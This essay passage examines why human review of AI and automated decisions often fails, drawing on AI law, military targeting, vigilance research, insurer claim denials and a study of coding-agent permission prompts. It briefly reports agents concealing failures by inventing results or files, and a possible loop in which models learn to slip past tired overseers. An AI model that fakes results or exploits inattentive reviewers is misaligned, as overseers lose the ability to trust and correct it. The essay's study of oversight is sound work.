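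| California's rules | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | With real review, the notice, access and opt-out duties do not apply | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or catch rate. Article 14(5) of the AI Act comes closest by setting a number of reviewers. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't require any measure of how well they review.

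Under the GDPR and California's rules, human review also releases a business from obligations, so the business has a reason to call its review real and little reason to check whether it is. An inspector can examine training records, job descriptions and the override button without learning whether the reviewer would ever press the button. None of the three laws requires testing whether reviewers catch known faults.

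### Twenty seconds and eighty-six seconds

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its tests don't apply to the decisions for which the advocacy group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Two recent wars show how hard it is for outsiders to apply the concept to those decisions.

*Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, describes an Israeli system of the same name. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

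The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

If the officers are right, the review was a rubber stamp for the most important error, which was mistaking a man for a militant. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but its catch rate for that error would be close to zero. The officers had causal power because they could have refused, but in 20 seconds they had almost no access to the evidence. If the military is right, the analysts' own examination was the main safeguard, and a short check at the end would matter less. An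 outsider would need records of what the analysts opened and rejected to decide between the two accounts, and neither account includes them.

On the officers' account, commanders knew that about one marking in ten was wrong and went ahead. If so, the tracing condition is met, because somebody understood the system and could answer for it. Like the commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon, the people in charge are responsible for the errors, but that does not make the errors acceptable.

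The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same issue at greater speed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

The figure alone is not enough to judge the quality of review. Giving each of 1,000 targets half an hour of one person's attention would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working one 12-hour shift each, which a large military headquarters could manage. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve them all in under six hours. Staff may also have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. To tell whether the review was careful, one would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how long each spent.

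One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. It also reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike.

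The reported causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer looking at the same old images would also have approved the strike, and would have needed a newer source more than extra time. If people ignored warnings, someone had the information but lacked the power to make others act on it. Only over-reliance on AI is a failure of scrutiny at the approval step. Amodei's statement that a human decides is about formal authority, and it would be true in all three cases.

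### Whether oversight mandates do harm

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that requirements for human oversight can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human input be meaningful.

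Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them, citing studies which suggest that they struggle to spot an algorithm's errors and override it at the right moments. Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to introduce an algorithm that is too flawed or too controversial to use by itself. If the check doesn't work, the public has the flawed algorithm and a false sense of security. The policy also shifts responsibility from the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it to the official who uses it.

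Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency went ahead.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the problem of the official at the desk. Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, and the technology keeps its reputation. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises the result as a person who absorbs responsibility without retaining meaningful control. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts blamed the operators. A light in the control room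 had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

According to Sterz and colleagues' account, those operators lacked epistemic access, so it was a mistake to hold them responsible for missing the open valve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would instead trace responsibility to whoever designed or approved the control room. People in this position seem to sense that they are less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. A company may therefore be unable to rely on such people to take care out of a sense of responsibility.

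Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still want to keep oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. A reviewer who catches a third of the faults spares a third of the people those faults would have hurt, as long as the review doesn't become an excuse for using a worse system.

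Review also gives people who have been wronged a means of recourse, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Even where the GDPR permits a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. California lets a business skip offering an opt-out from automated decisions if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision (Wagner, *Automated decision making under the microscope*, 2025). Someone appealing against a refused loan can point out that a debt belongs to a namesake, which a reviewer checking every application would probably never have noticed. An official who has to give reasons for a decision can also be questioned about them in court.

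I find this reply convincing for loans and job applications, where an appeal can still correct a mistake. It is much weaker where the harm is permanent or where people never learn that a machine was involved.

When a decision can't be appealed afterwards, as with an air strike, human review has to work beforehand. Green's demand for evidence that it does is hard to refuse.

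## Why scrutiny decays

A reviewer can start with the information, time, skill and authority that meaningful control requires and still catch fewer faults as the job goes on. Psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War, mostly in people who watch radar screens, X-ray images or cockpit instruments. Attention fades over a long watch, and people miss things that rarely appear. They also come to rely on a machine that is usually right, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Employers can make this worse by rewarding speed. Even an alert, skilled reviewer under no pressure may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the time.

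### Fading attention

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

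Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements, and the volunteers had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that a break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely.

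In one version of the test, the volunteers also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply, though the interruption probably helped more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, notes that performance improved when Mackworth interrupted people or told them how they were doing, but not when he urged them to be especially attentive.

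Many later experiments have confirmed the decline, which is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Researchers have measured something similar in jumping spiders. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a target from its background, or they may start to want stronger evidence before they report anything. A stricter standard lowers both the catch rate d and the false-alarm rate f. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that their volunteers had become more reluctant to report, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that theirs had become worse at seeing the target.

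Part of this disagreement comes from measurement. In many recent experiments, volunteers raise hardly any false alarms even at the start, so f has no room to fall. If they then become more reluctant to report a target, only d falls, and they seem less able to see it. They may also stop looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large study in 2022, they found evidence of such lapses where earlier work had seen a loss of sensitivity. The 2025 review accepts that some reported losses are artefacts of this kind, but not that all of them are.

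Some of the decline may be learning. In 1978, the psychologist A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that volunteers start out expecting more targets than there are. They report too many, then cut back until their reports roughly match the true number.

These experiments only partly resemble an approval gate. Mackworth's volunteers had only a moment to notice each skip, whereas a proposal waits until the reviewer deals with it. A reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can still read the file afterwards, but may press "approve" while distracted.

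### Rare faults

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for dangerous items in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that volunteers missed four times as large a share of the targets when targets appeared in 1% of searches instead of 50%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For an approval gate, it means the catch rate d tends to fall when the error rate p falls.

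Fewer targets are missed in total, however. Targets became 50 times rarer and each was four times as likely to be missed, so the number missed per thousand bags fell by a factor of about 12. Making faults rarer is still a large gain, provided the remaining faults are no worse than those eliminated.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards, as well as in volunteers. The effect also applies separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these, against 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who reliably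 stops an AI's common mistakes may therefore miss most of its rare ones.

Recent work has mostly revised the explanation for this finding, not the finding itself. One suggestion was that searchers get so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the button before they have finished looking. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses to mind wandering. This fits the lapses in the vigilance experiments, although many reviewers see errors in far fewer than 10% of the cases they check.

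The effect has also proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including putting two people on the same search and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that raised detection was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. The failure of forced slowness suggests that people can spend extra seconds without searching any better, so minimum review times may not improve scrutiny.

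### Trusting the machine

Someone reviewing an AI's proposals sees the machine's recommendation, while a baggage screener searches without one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Complacency is the related habit of checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated complacency in 1993 with 24 volunteers in a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, while the others caught about four-fifths. When volunteers only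 had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures with either system.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They attributed both to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks attend to whichever seems to need them most, and that is seldom a machine that has been working well.

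A programmer with a coding agent is in much the same position as the volunteers who had to steer. The programmer is usually busy with something else while the agent runs, and the agent's requests are interruptions. If the agent has behaved steadily for months, the programmer has little reason to give the next request full attention.

### Losing the skill to check

Breaks can restore attention, but lost skill takes much longer to recover. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short essay on industrial plants that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. But operators keep their skill by doing the routine work. After years of watching, even a formerly experienced operator may be out of practice,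 and will have to take over when conditions are most unusual.

Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person can't check that decision in time by working it out again. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Some direct evidence of lost skill has since come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop.

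An organisation can lose skill even if no individual does. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel about generative AI. People at the panel described experts who could not keep up with machine-written reports and sometimes had to "let it go". Tate and Yang warn that if those experts burn out and resign, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust the AI more and sign faster. This is commentary, without measurements. An employer who has stopped hiring juniors will also have trouble finding the next generation of experts.

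### Quotas and paperwork

Employers can discourage scrutiny by making it easier to accept a recommendation than to override it, for example by requiring a written report only for overrides. Quotas also discourage scrutiny, because a manager can count decisions much more easily than missed faults.

The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known case, though a disputed one. Its PxDx software (for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the treatment on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise the software proposes a denial, and the claim is refused if a company doctor, called a medical director, approves that proposal.

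In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Each month, the medical directors received a scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

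One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so appeals could correct few of the mistakes.

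Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that nobody loses care, because the review takes place after treatment. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also said that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. The 94% figure doesn't show how carefully the doctors work, because they see only the other 6%. Their quick signatures are still rubber stamps, although they do less harm if most of those claims do break Cigna's coverage rules.

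Cigna left scrutiny out of PxDx from the start to save the cost of opening each file, so the system isn't really a case of decay. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these cases.

Cigna's ordinary reviews are a better example of gradual pressure. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the work of Debby Day, a medical director who checked cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. She found errors, including a newborn's case filed under the mother's name and a proposed refusal of a neck scan for a patient who had injured a hip. Such checks take time, but Cigna's monthly dashboard listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna told Day to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. When she asked how often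 appeals overturned the directors' decisions, nobody would tell her.

Day and another former director said it was quickest to paste in the denial that the nurse had already drafted, which staff called "click and close". Cigna said that it did not know the phrase, that it does not allow rubber-stamping, and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It argued that approving every claim would be quicker still, since a denial needs a deeper review and a letter. The two accounts of speed are partly compatible, because the quicker answer is whichever one somebody has already written up. When an AI drafts the reasons for its own proposals, agreeing with it is almost always quicker.

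Patients brought a class action over PxDx in California in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of it proceed on 31 March 2025. Hilton (2025) reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Cigna's health plan required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived. Drozd dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). At that stage, a judge decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it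 occurred, and leaves the facts for later.

A third named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the same filing, the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

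### When not looking is the sensible choice

A reviewer may look less without being tired, biased or under pressure from a manager. Aghion and Tirole's boss investigated less as her subordinate's proposals improved, and a similar model can express that choice in minutes. Suppose that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a proposal catches a fault with probability

d(t) = D(1 − e^(−t/τ))

D is the catch rate the reviewer would approach with unlimited time, and τ (tau) sets how quickly they approach it. The catch rate reaches 63% of D after τ minutes and 86% after 2τ, so each additional minute adds less than the one before.

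Let L be what a missed fault costs the reviewer personally, in blame or a lost bonus, and let c be the cost to them of a minute's work. They choose t to maximise

p·L·d(t) − c·t

A little more time brings a gain of (p·L·D/τ)·e^(−t/τ) per minute, which shrinks as t grows. The reviewer should stop when the gain has fallen to c. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t* = τ·ln(p·L·D/(c·τ))

If the logarithm is negative, even the first moment of review costs more than it gains, and the best choice is zero.

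As an invented example, let τ be 10 minutes and L·D/(c·τ) be 200. For a reviewer who could eventually catch everything (D = 1), missing a fault is then as bad as losing 2,000 minutes of work, or about 33 hours. The reviewer spends 10·ln(10), or about 23 minutes, on each proposal if 5% are faulty, but no time at all if 0.5% are faulty, because ln(1) is zero.

A missed fault usually harms other people more than it harms the reviewer. If the harm to society is 100 times as large, the right review time at an error rate of 0.5% is 10·ln(100), or about 46 minutes. The table uses the same illustrative numbers, with D = 1.

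| Error rate | Time the reviewer chooses | Share of faults caught | Faulty approvals per 10,000 proposals | Right time for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 minutes | 95% | 50 | 76 minutes |
| 5% | 23 minutes | 90% | 50 | 69 minutes |
| 1% | 7 minutes | 50% | 50 | 53 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 50 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 10 | 30 minutes |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, the number of faulty approvals stays at 50. The reviewer checks less, by just enough to cancel the improvement, so the only benefit is saved time. A better AI reduces faulty approvals only after the reviewer has stopped checking.

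The result can be worse if the remaining faults are the serious ones. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 proposals are faulty, 50 of them gravely, and that the reviewer catches 90% of each kind. Five grave faults get through. Developers then improve the AI so that it no longer makes the minor faults, which leaves the 50 grave ones and an error rate of 0.5%. If the reviewer's stake hasn't changed, they stop checking, and all 50 get through, ten times as many as before the AI improved. An employer could prevent this by making the reviewer's stake rise with the harm, though few employees could bear a personal loss close to the harm of a disaster.

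The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In practice, they may estimate it from the faults they find, which leaves out the ones they miss. Suppose a reviewer starts with the correct estimate of 1.5%. They spend 11 minutes on each proposal, catch two-thirds of the faults and conclude that the rate is 1%. They cut their time to seven minutes, catch half, and conclude that it is 0.75%. At four minutes they catch a third, conclude that it is 0.5%, and stop reviewing, even though the AI has not changed. Learning of a missed fault would interrupt this decline, but for many decisions the reviewer learns of it late or never.

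The psychological experiments only partly support this model. Craig's volunteers adjusted their reports to how often targets appeared. But in Wolfe's baggage experiment, the share of targets missed rose fourfold, when it would have had to rise 50-fold to cancel the fall in prevalence. The model also assumes that a fault half as common is equally worth looking for if it matters twice as much to the reviewer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. So higher stakes for reviewers would probably improve scrutiny by less than the formula predicts. Mind-wandering is also involuntary, so a bonus may do little to reduce it.

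### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents combine most of these mechanisms and cause them to reinforce one another. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user begins to approve requests without much attention. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and becomes a poorer judge of the results. Training may then make the problem worse, because developers commonly use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny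 further.

The most direct evidence is about the shortcuts people take. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks). They also grew distant from the code they had to review. Other users have complained that approving an agent's requests is mind-numbing. Their accounts are good evidence of boredom, but they don't show how many faults bored users miss.

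Evidence that oversight itself destroys skill is thinner. Most of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who used AI or other automation to do a task, rather than people who checked an agent's work. One found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding doesn't show how often people catch problems when they review an agent's proposals. Bainbridge's reasoning makes it plausible that overseers lose skill in the same way, particularly if they no longer do any of the work themselves.

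The most speculative part is the training loop, in which training on tired people's approvals makes models better at getting past them. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They have evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents have concealed failures by inventing results or files, but this does not establish that the loop occurs. Developers could look for it by checking whether a model's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its users tire.

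Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas a person must authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is already running. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't rule it out.

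Reviewers may miss faults because they have lost the ability to find them or because they have stopped looking, and the remedies differ. An employer could test which is true by giving reviewers a few proposals with known faults, plenty of time and a reward for each fault they find. Reviewers who do well on the test but miss similar faults in their daily work still have the skill, and need more time or a stronger reason to look. Those who miss the faults in the test as well need practice at the work itself.

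## How much human reviewers catch

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people notice when a coding agent asks permission to do something dangerous, and most did not. Other researchers have measured how doctors, teachers and social workers respond to a machine's mistakes, and some of them did much better.

### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered an agent's permission prompts in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The replacement changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

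Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
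| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 89.0% of the commands by itself. Adding a tester would have raised that to 89.6%, or 943 commands, if each had behaved as they did alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a human check would have been most useful. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Some commands were probably easier than others for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous actions.

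Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether about one tester in seven reads everything or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer because assigning the reviewing to careful people would help only in the first case.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fading attention would explain the testers' decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, or whether the vendor chose the moment at random.

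The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. People may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. But knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a product to justify. It had designed the classifier to block destructive commands, and the test used clearly dangerous ones. It also gave no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers, and a classifier that blocked far too much would have done well on this test. These doubts affect the classifier's 89% more than the testers' 13.6%. If the testers refused safe prompts about as often as real users refuse all prompts (3% of the time), their d − f was about 0.11, close to the zero of a complete rubber stamp.

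Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in. The model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions, most of which the safety systems did not flag.

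### Commands and plans

Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them are clicking by reflex. The test makes that more plausible, but the testers' 13.6% catch rate is hard to reconcile with the 97% approval rate. If real users also caught 13.6% of the commands they should refuse, and never refused a sound one, about 22% of all commands would have to be faulty for refusals to reach 3%. Few programmers would keep using an agent that bad. So either real users catch more than the testers did, or many of their refusals are of harmless commands.

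The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. Many users had in effect removed the approval step before Anthropic changed the default.

People are much harder to please when the agent presents a plan for approval. They reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. This looks like far closer scrutiny, and it may be, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a user would refuse each step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of refusing at least one of n steps is

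1 − 0.97ⁿ

A user who looked no harder at each step could reject 39% of plans if a typical plan had about 16 steps.

Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design or have remembered something they forgot to ask for. The 39% is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it is not a catch rate, because nobody planted dangerous steps and counted how many people noticed them.

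### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what doctors do when an AI they have reason to trust begins to fail. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers told them the system was 96% accurate, but had set the advice themselves so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

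The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI's advice was always wrong, doctors in the last block were right only when they rejected the advice, so 58% is also the catch rate. That is far above the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the tasks differ. The doctors had to give their own answer each time, and ignoring the AI and tossing a coin would have caught half of its mistakes.

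In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants did worse. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake. Their review lowered accuracy when the AI was good. When the AI was bad, they did better than it did but worse than they would have done alone.

Requiring participants to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, did not help. Designers of review systems often recommend it because someone who already has a view should be harder to sway. In the last block, the half of participants who had to answer first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice from the start. The answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate as in earlier blocks, so some of them had been right and changed their minds.

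Changing their minds was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the doctor is right in 3.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.04) and only the AI in 19.2% (0.2 × 0.96), so when they disagree, the AI is six times as likely to be right. The participants' mistake was to keep trusting the advertised accuracy after the AI's performance had fallen below it. Schlicker and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, and suggest, tentatively, that they doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

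Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

The experiment was small, and 18 of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants heard recordings in a quiet room with no patient to examine. The AI's reliability only went down, and the mismatched pictures appeared with the worst advice, so the study can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the advice. A real malfunction might be easier to miss, because it could be subtler or intermittent, and a doctor on a ward has other tasks to attend to.

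### Experts who follow wrong advice

Radiologists did worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

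| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

We can work out a false-alarm rate, f, and a minimum catch rate, d, from the columns. A radiologist who gives the wrong rating despite a right suggestion has rejected a sound proposal, so f is about 20% for the inexperienced group. A radiologist who gives the right rating despite a wrong suggestion has rejected a faulty proposal, so d is at least 20% for the same group. It could be higher, because some may have rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong rating. The least experienced readers may therefore have rejected wrong suggestions hardly more often than right ones, which would make them nearly a complete rubber stamp even though they disagreed with the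 machine a fifth of the time. For the most experienced, d − f was at least 0.28.

Distrusting AI does little to stop reviewers from accepting its mistakes. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reported on an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work, a checklist of which parts were right, and a suggested score of five out of ten. Some teachers saw work that deserved eight, and others saw work that deserved two. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague.

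When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave final grades 22% further from the correct mark. When it was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Yet the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most said they did not want to use one. The effect was strongest among younger teachers and those most confident with technology. The researchers think a harsh score made the AI seem rigorous. The study used a single task with a fairly obvious answer, and teachers who mark alongside an AI for months might learn how it tends to score.

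Explaining an AI's recommendations may not help reviewers find its mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, people with the AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations. Both AI groups screened better than people working alone, but the written reasons made people agree with the AI more often without improving their decisions.

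An earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that reviewers who saw the AI's reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria than those who didn't, but the reasons made no difference on factual criteria. Experts and amateurs responded alike. Reviewers who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to override the AI when it failed an entry on factual grounds. The experiment used GPT-4, and current models write far better, so their reasons may well be more persuasive.

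Wrong advice also has to be weighed against the mistakes that good advice prevents. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in the neck arteries from written reports. Of 800 readings, they got 33 wrong with a language model's help that they had got right without it, but their most common mistake fell from 88 cases to 21. An employer would gladly accept that exchange unless the new mistakes were much worse than the old ones.

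### Where people corrected the machine

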